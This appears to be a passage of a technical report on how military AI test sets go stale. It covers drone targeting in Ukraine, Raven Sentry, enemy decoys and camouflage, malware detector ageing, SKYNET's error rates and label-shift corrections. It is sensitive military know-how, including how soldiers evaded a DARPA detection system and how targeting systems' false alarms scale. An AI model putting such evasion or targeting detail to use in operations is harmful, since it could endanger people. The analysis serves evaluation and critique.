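The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025) describes early problems with Russia's Lancet-3. Footage published in January 2024 showed one lock onto an armoured vehicle, then turn away at the last moment and hit a pile of debris. Other footage suggested that Lancets could hit some artillery and rocket launchers, but did not show them attacking camouflaged targets. Published strike videos are a poor basis for estimating a success rate, because each side chooses which ones to release.

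The institute does not attribute the Lancet's miss to a difference between training and combat data. Many other faults could cause such a miss, such as the tracker switching from the vehicle to a nearby object with similar edges.

On the Ukrainian side, a manufacturer that had tested such drones for almost two years called the technology "raw" in May 2025. Guidance usually worked on longer-range fixed-wing drones, but quadcopters struggled to get close enough to their targets and to follow moving ones. Cameras on first-person-view drones, which pilots fly using live video, could not recognise targets at 500 metres.

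Optics alone could explain that last failure. A camera with a 120° field of view covers a strip about 1,730 metres wide at that distance. If its image is 1,280 pixels across, a 7-metre tank appears about 5 pixels long, and more training data would not add the missing detail. The year before, the chief executive of another Ukrainian company had blamed weak guidance algorithms.

According to the Institute for the Study of War, neither Russia nor Ukraine was using AI-guided drones at scale by June 2025, and both had turned to drones controlled through fibre-optic cable, which cannot be jammed. But Russia was launching 30 to 50 drones a day of a type that reportedly selects targets without an operator's approval. Ukraine was testing a "mothership" that carries two smaller attack drones. The institute said it was unclear how effective either side's motherships were.

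Use of AI at the Ukrainian front has since grown, and The Insider's *General AI* (August 2026) describes an AI transformation under way there. *'Half a million hours of Ukraine conflict drone footage' to be used* (Hale, 2026) reports that Enabled Intelligence, which holds the big US labelling contract, plans to train new models on 500,000 hours of Ukrainian drone footage, about 57 years of continuous video. The footage should help supply the wrecks and armour that Maven's early data lacked, but footage of past strikes cannot by itself show how often a new drone would hit its target.

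### Raven Sentry and the patterns of one war

Models that predict events can be tied even more closely to one war. As US forces left Afghanistan, they had fewer analysts and aircraft to warn of insurgent attacks, so a team in Kabul built a model called Raven Sentry. Spahr (2024), who was chief of staff of the intelligence section there until July 2020, describes the project in *Raven Sentry*.

The team trained the model on three unclassified databases of past attacks on district and provincial centres. The model then monitored 17 commercial sources of geographic data, along with news reports and other open information. Warning signs included movement along old infiltration routes, unusual activity around mosques and civilians closing markets early. Several signs together could push the estimated risk above a threshold and trigger a warning.

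Other inputs raised or lowered the risk without being signs of a particular attack. Attacks were more likely when the temperature was above 4 °C, it was not raining and less than 30% of the moon's disc was lit. The moon meets that condition on about 37% of nights. Even if every attack came on such a night, the attack rate on those nights would be only 2.7 times the average, so moonlight is useful only in combination with other inputs.

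In October 2020, analysts judged Raven Sentry to be about 70% accurate. Spahr does not define the figure, and its meaning depends on how often attacks happen. One warning covered a 12-day window, from 1 to 12 July. If attacks come at random at an average rate of λ per day, the chance of at least one in a 12-day window is:

1 − e^(−12λ)

If a town is attacked every ten days on average, a randomly chosen window has a 70% chance of containing an attack, so a model whose warnings are right 70% of the time does no better than chance. If the town is attacked every 100 days on average, a random window has only an 11% chance of containing an attack, and a model whose warnings are right 70% of the time would be impressive.

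In testing, the model flagged more than 41 attacks in five historically violent provinces, usually more than 48 hours ahead. Spahr gives no count of missed attacks or false alarms, and the team accepted some false alarms to avoid missing attacks. The training examples came from attacks reported in the press, which is more likely to cover large, visible ones.

Some of the patterns were stable over decades. The team drew on attack templates from the Soviet war of the 1980s, and some modern attacks took place at the same locations and time of year, with identical weapons. This suggests a model can remain useful for that long if the geography and way of fighting stay the same.

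But those patterns came from small groups moving on foot or by road through places where local people noticed them. A market may close early because traders have heard that fighters are nearby, but the traders would have no such warning of a missile fired from 300 km away. An army planning an armoured offensive gives different signs, such as fuel depots and field hospitals near a border, and a model trained on Afghan raids would not have learned to connect these with an attack.

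The war changed within Afghanistan too. The team used the behaviour of friendly forces as one factor in predicting attacks, and those forces were leaving. Spahr warns that such models need constant maintenance as conditions and sources of information change. Raven Sentry ran full-time for about ten months before the war ended in August 2021. Spahr reports no accuracy figure for the last weeks, when the Taliban went from raiding provincial centres to capturing and holding them.

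## How enemy adaptation makes test sets go stale

Enemy behaviour, unlike the weather, can change in response to a model's success, so a good model can shorten the useful life of its own test set. If a recogniser helps to destroy parked tanks, the surviving crews have a reason to hide theirs better, and the front stops looking like the images in the test set.

Enemy crews who keep their vehicles hidden or far from the front lower the model's recall, but they also fight less effectively, which partly offsets the loss for the model's owner.

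### When the data depend on the model

In *Performative Prediction* (2020), Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues formalized this kind of shift. One of their examples is a bank that charges a high interest rate to a borrower it considers risky, which makes the borrower more likely to default. They write D(θ) for the distribution of inputs and labels that results when people act on a model with parameters θ. The model's average error on D(θ) is its performative risk.

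A test set comes from an earlier distribution, D(φ), where φ is whatever model was in service when someone gathered the data. The error that the test misses is:

E[L(f(x), y)] over D(θ) − E[L(f(x), y)] over D(φ)

Here f is the new model in both terms. The weather can change, but no model affects it, so weather alone contributes nothing to this difference.

The usual response is to retrain on the data that the last model's use produced. A model is a stable point if no other available model has a lower error on the data its own use produces, so retraining leaves it unchanged. A team that reached a stable point could stop retraining, and a test set gathered while that model was in service would stay valid.

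A simple example with decoys shows when this can happen. Suppose a model gives the probability q that a tank-shaped object is a real tank. If the model never trusts such objects (q = 0), the enemy builds few decoys and 80% of the objects are real. The more the model trusts them, the more decoys the enemy builds:

share that are real = 0.8 − kq, but never below 0

Here k measures how strongly the enemy reacts, and each retraining sets q to the share just observed. With k = 0.5, q is 80%, 40%, 60%, 50% and 55% in successive versions and settles at about 53%. With k = 1.2, q alternates between 80% and 0% forever, so each version matches the latest data perfectly in testing but is badly wrong once in use.

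Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges if the loss is smooth and strongly convex (shaped like a bowl) and the data shift little enough when the model changes. For the decoys, with squared error as the loss, this condition is k below 1. They also give an example in which the outcome flips when the prediction crosses one half. Retraining then makes the prediction alternate between 1 and 0, and no stable point exists.

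Even a stable model may not be useful. At 53%, the model in the first case can barely tell a tank from a decoy.

### Why the assumptions may fail in war

The theory assumes that deploying the same model at two different times produces the same distribution. But an enemy that has received better camouflage nets since March will react differently to the same model in September. The enemy also sees only the strikes, not the model, so it may take weeks to react. Data from the first few days after an update could look reassuring only because the enemy has not yet reacted.

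Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments*, dispute another assumption, that a small change in the model causes only a small change in behaviour. They call such restrictions "patently false in practice". Their example is doctors who treat every patient above a fixed risk, so a tiny change in a score can change whether a patient is treated. A confidence threshold for attacking a target would have the same effect.

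Farina and Perdomo avoid the problem by choosing at random among several models. They show that some mixture is always stable, however sharply people react, as long as the reaction to each model stays the same over time. For convex losses, their method finds a stable mixture in a number of deployments roughly proportional to the number of parameters. The method is little help with a neural network, whose loss is not convex and which may have 100 million parameters. In a war, each deployment also exposes soldiers to an untried model.

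### Changed appearance and behaviour in Ukraine

Both armies in Ukraine frequently use inflatable tanks, false artillery positions and advanced camouflage, which confuse recognition software and human operators alike, according to CSIS. Crews have also added cages and plates to vehicles as protection against drones. Units have spread out, and many attackers now move on foot or by motorcycle instead of in armoured columns. These changes affect an old test set in different ways:

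| Change | What differs from the old images | Likely error in the old score |
|---|---|---|
| Decoys | Fewer of the tank-shaped objects are tanks | Precision too high |
| Added armour | The outline of a real tank | Recall for tanks too high |
| Dispersal | Fewer vehicles in each square kilometre | Precision too high |
| Infantry in place of vehicles | The mix of classes | Overall recall too high if people are harder to detect |

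If a model marks every tank-shaped object as a tank, an increase in decoys from 5% to 40% of those objects lowers its precision from 95% to 60% but leaves recall unchanged. Dispersal can lower precision even more. A model with 80% recall and one false alarm per square kilometre has 80% precision when there are five vehicles per square kilometre, but 29% when there is one vehicle per two square kilometres.

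Most of these changes would probably have happened without recognition software, because soldiers also hide from human drone pilots. To find out how much a particular model contributed, evaluators could run a frozen copy of it on video from sectors where the army uses the model and from sectors where it doesn't. If recall dropped only in the sectors where the model is used, that would suggest the enemy is reacting to it.

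Zvook, a Ukrainian network of acoustic sensors, recognises drones and missiles by their sound. When a new type appears, the team needs about a week to collect enough recordings to train on, according to CSIS. In December 2024, Ukrainian forces attacked near Lyptsi with dozens of ground robots and small drones but no infantry. A Russian test set of soldiers and crewed vehicles would have included none of the attacking force.

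CSIS also says that recognition software can see through some decoys and camouflage that fool people, but needs continuous battlefield data to stay accurate. The delay before Ukraine shares its combat footage therefore matters more for camouflage than for terrain. Other armies are likely to use deception too. *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Burdette, 2026) advises the US military to look for ways to use AI in operations that exploit deception.

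### The Marines and the cardboard box

Tests usually rely on people who cooperate. Task & Purpose's *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box* recounts a trial, from Paul Scharre's book *Four Battlegrounds*, of a robotic system DARPA was developing to detect people approaching a squad. Marines spent six days walking around in front of it to provide training data. On the seventh day, they stopped cooperating and tried to reach the robot and touch it without being detected.

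The system detected none of the eight Marines. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box, and one held a fir tree in front of him.

A Marine under a box looks different but should still be labeled a person, so this was a covariate shift. A test set drawn from the first six days would have shown only ordinary walking, and a high score on it would not have predicted what happened on the seventh.

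The trial was small. Zero detections in eight independent attempts would be compatible with a true detection rate of up to 31%, at 95% confidence, and the upper limit is higher here because some Marines worked in pairs, so their attempts were not independent. Task & Purpose does not report how often the system detected people walking normally in the trial, so the size of the drop is unknown. Scharre also cautioned that the result did not reflect what AI could do by 2023.

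Regardless of those numbers, the Marines found their own ways to avoid detection, which a test with cooperative subjects would include only if the author of its script had thought of them. Testers can measure how much evasion lowers recall by having the same people first walk normally and then try to avoid detection, and reporting recall separately for each. One such trial still samples only one squad's ideas, and retraining on somersaults would not prepare the system for other tactics the next squad might try.

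US policy already calls for tests of this kind for some weapons. The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023) quotes a Pentagon directive under which DOT&E evaluates whether autonomous weapons have been rigorously tested in realistic conditions, "including potential adversary action".

### Cyber defence

The best measurements of how data age come from cyber defence, where attackers constantly change their software and researchers have millions of dated samples. In a RAND study, Steier and colleagues found distribution shift in standard data for both network intrusion and malware (harmful software), and concluded that the recency of training data matters as well as its quality. If only recent data are useful, there is less to train on, which limits performance.

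Haque, Hossain and colleagues (2025), in *LAMDA*, collected about a million Android apps from 2013 to 2025, leaving out 2015. They trained detectors on apps from 2013 and 2014, holding back the last month of each year for testing, then tested them on later years. The results for LightGBM, which combines many decision trees, were:

| Test apps from | F1 | Malware missed | Harmless apps flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
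| 2013–14 | 97.5% | 1.7% | 2.7% |
| 2016–17 | 59.5% | 50.5% | 1.9% |
| 2018–25 | 47.2% | 64.1% | 1.3% |

False alarms became rarer as the detector got worse, so users who judged it by false alarms would have thought it was improving. Some of the fall in F1 may come from malware making up a smaller share of the data in certain years, but this does not affect the percentage of malware missed.

Some of the lost performance may be recoverable without retraining. In *McNdroid*, Kamol, Lopez and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment and found that LightGBM's F1 fell from 91.6% to 40.3% in the nearer years and 35.7% in the later ones. But the chance that it scored a random malicious app above a random harmless one fell only from 98% to 82%, then rose to 84%. The old threshold for flagging apps as malicious may therefore account for part of the loss, and resetting it could recover some detections.

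Some of the ageing also has causes other than attackers. *AnoShift* (Dragoi, Burceanu and colleagues, 2022) studied ten years of traffic to decoy computers at Kyoto University. The detector that did best on the training period, 2006–10, scored 92.7 there on the same ranking measure, where 50 is guessing, but 87.0 on 2011–13 and 34.5 on 2014–15. One likely cause of the drop was a jump in DNS traffic (lookups of internet addresses) from 4% of the total in 2013 to 37% in 2014.

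Other detectors age much more slowly. In *AsmRAG* (2026), the F1 of an established malware detector fell from 94.8% to 90.5% between samples from mid-2023 and the second half of 2024. *Moirae* (2026) reports a system of language-model agents that kept an accuracy of about 87–92% on Android apps from 2017 to 2021 without training on earlier samples. An older detector fell from 92.5% to 61.5% over the same years. But the language model had probably learned from text written after 2021, so unlike the older detector, it was not tested on apps newer than its training data.

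These rates do not transfer directly to tanks, because an army cannot quickly replace its vehicles, while a malware author can change a program and release it the same day. An army can change nets and decoys faster than vehicles, so a military evaluator would need to measure how quickly test data goes stale for each kind of target.

### Measuring age and setting an expiry date

A random split hides ageing because it puts examples from every month into both the training and test sets. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) uses the term temporal bias for training data that include examples newer than the test examples. It also points out that no way of splitting a single snapshot can reveal change over time.

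The remedy is to split the data by date and test on successively later periods. Lee, Jung and Jeong (2026) did this in *DRIFT* for web addresses that malware generates to contact its controllers. They trained each model on data from one year, then tested it on that year and every later year up to 2025. Every training set had 3 million addresses, half of them harmless, so training set size could not explain differences in the models' results.

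An ageing curve plots accuracy against the time gap between training and test data. For military images, the gap should be measured from the date of recording, because footage may reach an archive months later. *EXE-Bench* (2026) warns that earlier work on malware ignored how many samples each period contained. If a month has only 20 independent targets, an accuracy of 80% has a standard error of about 9 percentage points, so a sudden drop may be noise.

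Seasonal changes can also be mistaken for ageing. If a model trained on summer images fails in February, the cause may be snow. A fairer comparison is to train one model on the latest full year of images and another on the year before, so that both training sets include winter, and then test both models on the same February images.

The curve shows how far an old score overstates current performance:

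overstatement = A(gap in the test) − A(gap in use)

Suppose a model trained on data up to December is tested on images from January, and its recall falls by 2 points a month. By June, the January score is about 10 points too high. If users can tolerate an error of 4 points, they can rely on that score only until March.

Steier and colleagues recommend estimating such a decay rate, and from it how long a system can last before it needs complete retraining. They also recommend the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which compares old and new values of one measurement, such as the length of each detected object:

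KS = largest value of |F_old(x) − F_new(x)|

F(x) is the share of objects with a value of x or less. With 200 independent objects in each group, a KS value above about 0.14 would arise by chance less than 5% of the time. The test needs no labels, so evaluators can run it every day. But a good decoy has the same length as a tank, so evaluators still need some fresh labelled images to detect decoys.

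Enemy behaviour can also change suddenly, and a curve fitted to past months will not predict such a change. A test set therefore needs an expiry date, and it should stop counting as valid for the affected targets before then if there is a first confirmed sighting of a new decoy or type of armour.

### Is fast retraining enough?

An army can retrain models as they become outdated. *TESSERACT* (2024), a study of 259,230 Android apps over five years, found that periodic tuning could greatly improve the performance of malware detectors. Ukrainian companies favour small models partly because they can update them quickly, and Zvook's team can send a new version to every sensor remotely.

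Lee and colleagues found that yearly retraining brought only short-lived gains. Models trained on 2023 data started with low error rates but got much worse within one or two years. Weekly retraining would leave less time for this decay, but it would not remove the other obstacles they describe: noticing that the data have changed, getting correct labels for the new cases and having a sound model to start from.

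Faster retraining also leaves less time to test each version. To measure a recall of about 90% to within 5 points, an evaluator needs roughly 140 independent targets. If the army can confirm 20 vehicles with the new camouflage each week, collecting 140 takes seven weeks. With weekly updates, the version under test would be seven updates behind by then. If half of the vehicles were used for training, collecting the test set would take 14 weeks.

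Skipping the test is risky because a new version can be worse than the one it replaces. A model retrained on camouflaged tanks may lose accuracy on plain ones, an effect called catastrophic forgetting. The National Academies also warn that an enemy may manipulate the data used for retraining. An expired test set can still reveal lost accuracy on older targets, but it can't show how well the new version handles current ones.

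How much testing an update needs depends on what happens when the updated system is wrong. Ukrainian forces use Zvook's alerts mainly to decide when to switch on a radar, which then checks the target. A false alarm reveals the radar's position for a while, and other sensors may still catch a drone that Zvook misses, so releasing an update after a short test can be reasonable. A weapon that attacks without a further check can be updated only as often as each update can be adequately tested.

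## Rare targets and balanced test sets

Even an up-to-date test set can mislead if targets are much more common in it than in the field. Half of the test images may show a tank, while a drone crossing a region passes thousands of barns, tractors and bushes for every tank. Under this prevalence shift, a model can have the same recall as in testing, yet nearly all of its detections can be false.

### How precision depends on prevalence

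Suppose a model examines N candidates, of which a share p are targets. It detects a share R of the targets (its recall) and wrongly flags a share F of the non-targets (its false-alarm rate). That makes RpN correct detections and F(1 − p)N false ones. Precision is the correct detections divided by all detections, so N cancels out:

precision = Rp / (Rp + F(1 − p))

For a model with a recall of 95% and a false-alarm rate of 2%:

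| Share of candidates that are targets | Precision | False detections per correct one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 (balanced test set) | 97.9% | 0.02 |
| 1 in 10 | 84.1% | 0.2 |
| 1 in 100 | 32.4% | 2 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 4.5% | 21 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.5% | 211 |

The model is the same in every row. Better recall would hardly help in the last row, because precision would be only 0.5% even if the model detected every target. Half of the detections would be right only if the false-alarm rate fell from 2% to about 0.01%. Readers therefore can't tell what share of alerts are right from a recall figure published alone, like the 70% for Ukraine's detection system.

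### Why test sets contain so many targets

Some datasets contain only images with targets. Every image in MSTAR's standard test has a vehicle in the middle, so the model only has to classify the vehicle. Few buyers want to pay annotators to review images without targets.

Balance also has a statistical justification, because a later correction for the real mix of classes is least reliable for classes that were scarce in the original data. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) advises developers who can't predict the future mix to collect equal numbers of each class.

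A balanced test set does no harm if the evaluator reports recall and the false-alarm rate separately, since anyone can then calculate precision at the expected prevalence. But a balanced set has too few non-targets to measure a very low false-alarm rate. If a model raises no false alarms on 1,000 independent non-targets, the upper bound on its false-alarm rate is 0.3% by the 3/n rule. With one target per 10,000 candidates and a recall of 95%, its precision could still be as low as 3%.

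The non-targets in test sets are also often too easy to tell from targets. Suppose 1% of the non-targets in the field are lookalikes, such as tractors and wrecks, and the model flags half of those but only 0.1% of everything else. Its false-alarm rate in the field is then about 0.6%. A test set without lookalikes would give a rate of 0.1%, which would raise the predicted precision at one target per 10,000 from 1.6% to 8.7%.

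### False alarms per square kilometre and per hour

When a model searches a large image, the number of non-targets depends partly on how engineers set up the search. Many detectors examine overlapping squares, and doubling the number of squares can halve the false-alarm rate per square without reducing the number of false alarms the analyst sees.

*Measuring economic activity from space* (2021) describes a detector of flying aircraft that considers up to 20 million candidates in one satellite image. One false alarm in such an image is a rate of 0.000005%, which means little to a user. The researchers also reported 7.6 false alarms a month, or less than one per airport. They got this figure by checking the model's 25,747 detections, of which 410 were wrong. That check needs no labels for the rest of the imagery, but it can't reveal aircraft the model missed.

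False alarms per hour is the useful measure for a sensor that runs continuously. Radar engineers typically want a false-alarm probability below one in a million, according to *A Survey on Detection, Tracking, and Classification of Aerial Threats using Radars* (2022). If a radar tests a million cells in each scan and scans every ten seconds, a probability of one in a million still produces about 360 false alarms an hour. Radars can hold the rate steady by adjusting the detection threshold to the background noise, but false alarms remain common in searches for small and stealthy aircraft because their echoes are so weak.

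For imagery, the equivalent is false alarms per square kilometre, written α. If there are d targets per square kilometre:

precision = Rd / (Rd + α)

*SIMPL* (2021), a study of synthetic overhead images, reports recall at fixed values of α, the number of false detections per square kilometre. It also converts α into work for analysts. A typical detection in the study covers 40 × 40 metres, or 0.16% of a square kilometre, so analysts have to inspect an extra 0.16α% of the imagery.

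### What ten false detections per square kilometre cost

By the *SIMPL* conversion, checking the ten false detections per square kilometre that *Point, click, destroy* reports for Maven would mean inspecting only 1.6% of the imagery, which sounds manageable. The total depends on the area:

hours of checking = area × α × seconds per check / 3,600

The Crimean peninsula covers about 27,000 square kilometres. At Maven's reported false-alarm rate, one search of it would produce 270,000 false detections, which would take analysts 750 hours to dismiss at ten seconds each. *Globally-scalable Automated Target Recognition (GATR)* (2020) describes software that searches Crimea for aircraft in 12 hours. If that software had Maven's false-alarm rate, more than 60 analysts would have to work without a break to keep up.

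Some targets are much easier to detect. Fracking wells, for example, aren't camouflaged as military targets can be. In a blind test on wells in North Dakota, GATR had a recall of 90% and a precision of 85%. It also found 3,200 wells in 119,000 square kilometres of Pennsylvania. If its precision was the same there, it made one false detection per 250 square kilometres, about 1/2,500 of Maven's rate.

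The Maven figure is reported without the type of target, the confidence threshold or the recall, and it is unclear how many of the false detections reached a person. According to Kraus, one officer described approving the algorithm's conclusions as "Accept. Accept. Accept." That pace is reckless unless earlier filtering has removed nearly all the errors.

Low precision can be acceptable when a false alarm costs little. *Point, click, destroy* recounts how an analyst took 40 seconds to notice a shepherd walking into view just before a drone strike. When Maven's staff later ran the same video through the software, it detected him in less than a second. A false alarm in that role would only delay a strike. (One video that the testers already knew to contain a man is weak evidence of how often the software would find the next one.)

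### SKYNET and the seven couriers

Rarity is an even bigger problem for systems that score people. SKYNET was a US National Security Agency (NSA) programme that searched Pakistani phone records for people who behaved like couriers for al-Qaeda's leaders. Most of what outsiders know about its testing comes from NSA's *SKYNET* (2015), a set of leaked slides dated June 2012. Analysts scored about 55 million phone identifiers that had been seen in Pakistan and had not left Pakistan and Afghanistan. The data had 80 features describing travel and calling habits.

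The analysts had only seven known courier phones, each a phone number paired with a SIM identity. They held out one, trained a model to tell the other six from random Pakistani users, and checked whether the model could find the held-out one. They repeated this for each of the seven. They used 100,000 random users and assumed that none was a courier. That assumption is fairly safe, because even if Pakistan had 1,000 couriers, a random 100,000 users would include about two.

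The choice of non-targets had a large effect on the measured error rates. The first model compared each phone with the average profile of the known couriers. In initial experiments, its miss rate and false-alarm rate were equal at 10–20%. It did "much worse" once the analysts restricted the non-targets to phones seen in Pakistan that had stayed in the region, the phones a real search would have to sort through.

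A random forest, which combines many decision trees, did better, with a false-alarm rate of 0.18% "if we're allowed to miss half of them", according to one slide. The analysts then added training examples from intelligence reports that contained the word "courier", and the rate fell to 0.008%.

Applied to 55 million phones, 0.18% is 99,000 false alarms and 0.008% is 4,400. If there were 1,000 couriers and the model found half, its precision would be 0.5% at the higher rate and 10% at the lower one. With 100 couriers, it would be 0.05% and 1.1%. The slides give no estimate of the number of couriers, so nobody can calculate the real precision from them. (The 90% reported for Lavender has the opposite gap, a precision without a recall.)

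Both error rates are also uncertain. The false alarm rate of 0.008% is eight people among 100,000 users, and sampling noise alone would be compatible with about 1,900 to 8,700 false alarms nationwide. Recall was measured on seven phones. Finding four of them is compatible with a true recall between 18% and 90%, and the slides don't show whether the phones belonged to seven different people.

The extra training examples raise another doubt because the analysts kept only phones with "interesting" travel patterns, so they partly chose examples that matched their expectations of a courier. A second measure, based on how high the held-out couriers ranked, became slightly worse after the examples were added.

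Adding features also increases the number of innocent people who match several of them by coincidence, as *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025) warns. Suppose analysts flag anyone with at least five unusual habits, each independent of the others and found in 1% of people. If they track 20 habits, about 75 of 55 million people qualify by chance. If they track 80, about 71,000 do. SKYNET used a random forest, which doesn't simply count habits, so it may have avoided many of these chance matches, but seven couriers are very few examples for learning which of 80 features matter.

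### What critics said, and what the slides leave out

In the slides' one result from the full population, 21 of the 500 highest-scoring phones were already "tasked" (selected by the NSA for surveillance), compared with 0.64 expected by chance. So the model was much better than random at finding phones that interested the agency. But a tasked phone does not necessarily belong to a courier, and The Intercept (2015) noticed members of Pakistan's intelligence service on the list. The slides also do not make clear whether the 21 include phones from the added training examples, which the model would naturally score highly.

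The top-scoring phone among those that travelled between Peshawar and Lahore belonged to Ahmad Muaffaq Zaidan, Al Jazeera's bureau chief in Islamabad. He had interviewed Osama bin Laden, and his work required travel and contacts similar to a courier's. The slides label him a member of al-Qaeda and give a watch-list number, so the government apparently suspected him before SKYNET scored him. The Intercept reported that Zaidan "absolutely" denied membership. CPJ (2015), a press-freedom group, objected to treating legitimate newsgathering as evidence of terrorism. A random sample of 100,000 users would contain very few journalists who interview militants, so the measured false-alarm rate could be low even if the model flagged them all.

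Patrick Ball, of the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, called the NSA's methods "ridiculously optimistic", according to Privacy International's *NSA SKYNET may have killed thousands of innocent people*. According to The Hacker News' *NSA's Top-Secret SKYNET May Be Killing Thousands of Innocent Civilians With Drones* (2016), his main objections were that the NSA had very few known terrorists to train and test on, and that a test is unsound if it reuses training records. The first objection is clearly right. The second doesn't apply to the seven couriers, because the analysts held each one out, but the slides don't show whether they also split the 100,000 other users into training and test groups.

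This evidence does not support the headlines about thousands of deaths. The slides mention no strikes and call their findings preliminary. A second leaked presentation, NSA's *SKYNET* (2015), subtitled "Applying Advanced Cloud-based Behavior Analytics", lists the courier models as one tool among many and includes a "human in the loop" to evaluate travel reports. Michael Hayden, a former NSA director, said in 2014 that "we kill people based on metadata", but he was speaking about US practice in general. The NSA declined to answer The Intercept's questions about how it used SKYNET's results.

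### Correcting the probabilities and the threshold

If a model gives probabilities and the evaluator knows the field prevalence, a simple correction is available. By Bayes' rule, P(y | x) is proportional to P(x | y) P(y). If each class looks the same in both settings, only P(y) changes, so:

P_field(y | x) ∝ P_train(y | x) × P_field(y) / P_train(y)

Suppose a model trained on equal numbers of tanks and other objects gives a candidate a 99% chance of being a tank, which is odds of 99 to 1. If only one candidate in 10,000 is a tank in the field, the odds corrected for that rarity are 99 to 9,999, or about a 1% chance. For the corrected probability to reach 50%, the model's original score would have to be 99.99%. Few test sets are large enough to check whether a model's scores are calibrated that close to certainty.

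The user then has to choose a threshold for the corrected probability. Expected cost is lowest when the user acts on every candidate above:

threshold = cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

If missing a tank is 199 times as bad as making a wasted check, an analyst should check any candidate with more than a 0.5% probability of being a tank, including the one at 1%. A commander deciding whether to fire would need a far higher probability. Neither threshold changes the order in which the model ranks the candidates, so a tank ranked below a thousand tractors stays there.

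### Estimating prevalence without labels

Usually nobody knows the field prevalence. Lipton and colleagues estimate it from the model's own outputs on unlabelled field data, a method they call black-box shift estimation. With two classes, the share of candidates that the model flags is:

share flagged = Rq + F(1 − q)

Here q is the unknown share of targets. Solving for it gives:

q = (share flagged − F) / (R − F)

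If the earlier model flags 11.3% of vehicles on a road, the estimated share of tanks is (0.113 − 0.02) / 0.93, or 10%. With more classes, the evaluator uses the confusion matrix, a table of how often the model gives each answer for each true class, and solves one equation per class. The method works even if the model is inaccurate or badly calibrated, but the matrix must be invertible, which with two classes means that R and F differ, and the training data must include every class that occurs in the field.

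The method works poorly for very rare targets. If one candidate in 10,000 is a tank, the model flags 2.009% of candidates instead of the 2% it would flag with no tanks at all. An evaluator who measured F on 10,000 non-targets would know F only to within about 0.14 percentage points. The resulting error in q is about 15 times the true share, and nearly half of such estimates would be negative. Estimating q to within a quarter of its true value would take about 36 million non-targets.

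Lipton and colleagues recognise that rare classes can get negative weights, and they set those weights to zero before retraining. This is a sensible precaution for the handwritten digits used in many of their experiments, but if the rare class is a missile launcher, a weight of zero would make the retraining ignore every example of it.

Another method, from Saerens and colleagues in 2002, starts with the training shares, corrects every probability, averages the results to get new shares, and repeats until the shares settle. *A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation* (2020) explains that the method treats the model's outputs as true probabilities, so poor calibration can make its estimates inaccurate. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) reports a newer method that consistently beat the 2002 method at several levels of calibration and shift. The tests used digits and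 small everyday photographs, so they don't show how well the newer method would work with one target in 10,000.

### When the classes stop looking the same

All of these corrections assume that P(x | y) stays the same, meaning that tanks and non-targets still look as they did in the old data. In war, this is especially doubtful for non-targets, because that class covers everything else in the picture. When an army moves from the desert to a town, the non-targets change from rocks and scrub to cars and rooftops.

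Suppose a model has a recall of 95% and a false-alarm rate of 0.5% in the desert, but its false-alarm rate in the town is 4%. If the town has no tanks, the model flags 4% of the candidates there. An evaluator using the desert figures would calculate (0.04 − 0.005) / 0.945 and conclude that 3.7% of the candidates are tanks. Correcting the probabilities with that share would raise the model's confidence in its false alarms.

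Lipton and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption fails when some unrecorded factor affects both the inputs and the labels. Terrain often affects both, since it changes the background and determines where tanks can go. They suggest reweighting the old data to match the estimated class shares and comparing the result with the new, unlabelled data. If the two differ by more than sampling noise can explain, the inputs within at least one class have probably changed.

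*A generalized approach to label shift* (2025) offers a weaker assumption for when someone has recorded the relevant factor, such as terrain. The share of each class may change differently for each value of that factor, as long as the remaining features keep the same distribution within each combination of class and value. An army could then estimate the share of tanks separately on roads, in woods and in towns, if it had labelled examples from each.

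Analysts can check the model most directly by labelling a random sample of its detections in the new area. With 200 independent detections, they would know the model's precision to within about 7 percentage points. Measuring recall takes much more work because they also have to search imagery without the model's help. If there is one tank per 100 square kilometres, finding 20 tanks means searching about 2,000 square kilometres by eye.

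## Detecting targets the model has never seen

Corrections for prevalence don't work if the field contains a class that is missing from the training data, such as a missile launcher an enemy has kept hidden until war begins. Open-set recognition lets a classifier label an input as "none of the known classes". Out-of-distribution detection more broadly flags any input unlike the training data.

### Why an unknown object can get a confident label

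A neural network classifier computes a score v for each of its N known classes. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities:

P(class j) = e^(v_j) / (e^(v₁) + … + e^(v_N))

The model's probabilities add up to 1 across the known classes, so it cannot assign any probability to "none of these". With scores of 4 for "tank" and 2 for "truck", the probability of "tank" is 88%. If an unfamiliar launcher has some tank-like features that are more exaggerated than any in the training data, and both scores double as a result, the model's confidence in "tank" rises to 98%.

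Boult and colleagues write in *Learning and the Unknown* that "uncertain is not unknown". *Towards Open Set Deep Networks* (Bendale and Boult, 2016) shows an artificial image that a network classified as a baseball with almost 100% probability, though no person would recognise it as one.

Scheirer, Rocha and colleagues (2013), in *Toward Open Set Recognition*, proposed a way to measure the problem. They call the region far from all known examples open space. The open-space risk is the share of the region labelled as a given class that lies in open space:

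open-space risk = ∫_O f(x) dx / ∫_S f(x) dx

Here f(x) is 1 where the model outputs "tank" and 0 elsewhere, O is the open space, and S is a large ball that contains the open space and the tanks in the training data.

Suppose a model identifies tanks only by vehicle length, up to 30 metres. The training tanks are 6 to 8 metres long, and lengths more than 1 metre outside that range count as open space. If the model labels everything longer than 5.5 metres a tank, 21 of those 24.5 metres are open space, so the open-space risk is 86%. An upper limit of 9.5 metres would reduce the risk to 12.5%. A very tight limit would reject real tanks with a mine plough on the front, so Scheirer and colleagues minimise the sum of the open-space risk and a weighted error on the training data.

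### New classes, new conditions and broken inputs

An unfamiliar input can call for quite different responses:

| Input | Example | What a military system should do |
|---|---|---|
| New class | A launcher absent from training | Answer "unknown vehicle", save the images and alert an analyst |
| Known class in new conditions | A T-72 under snow | Name it correctly, and ask for a check if accuracy in snow is low or unmeasured |
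| Broken or meaningless input | A frame scrambled by jamming | Discard it, warn the operator and switch to another sensor |

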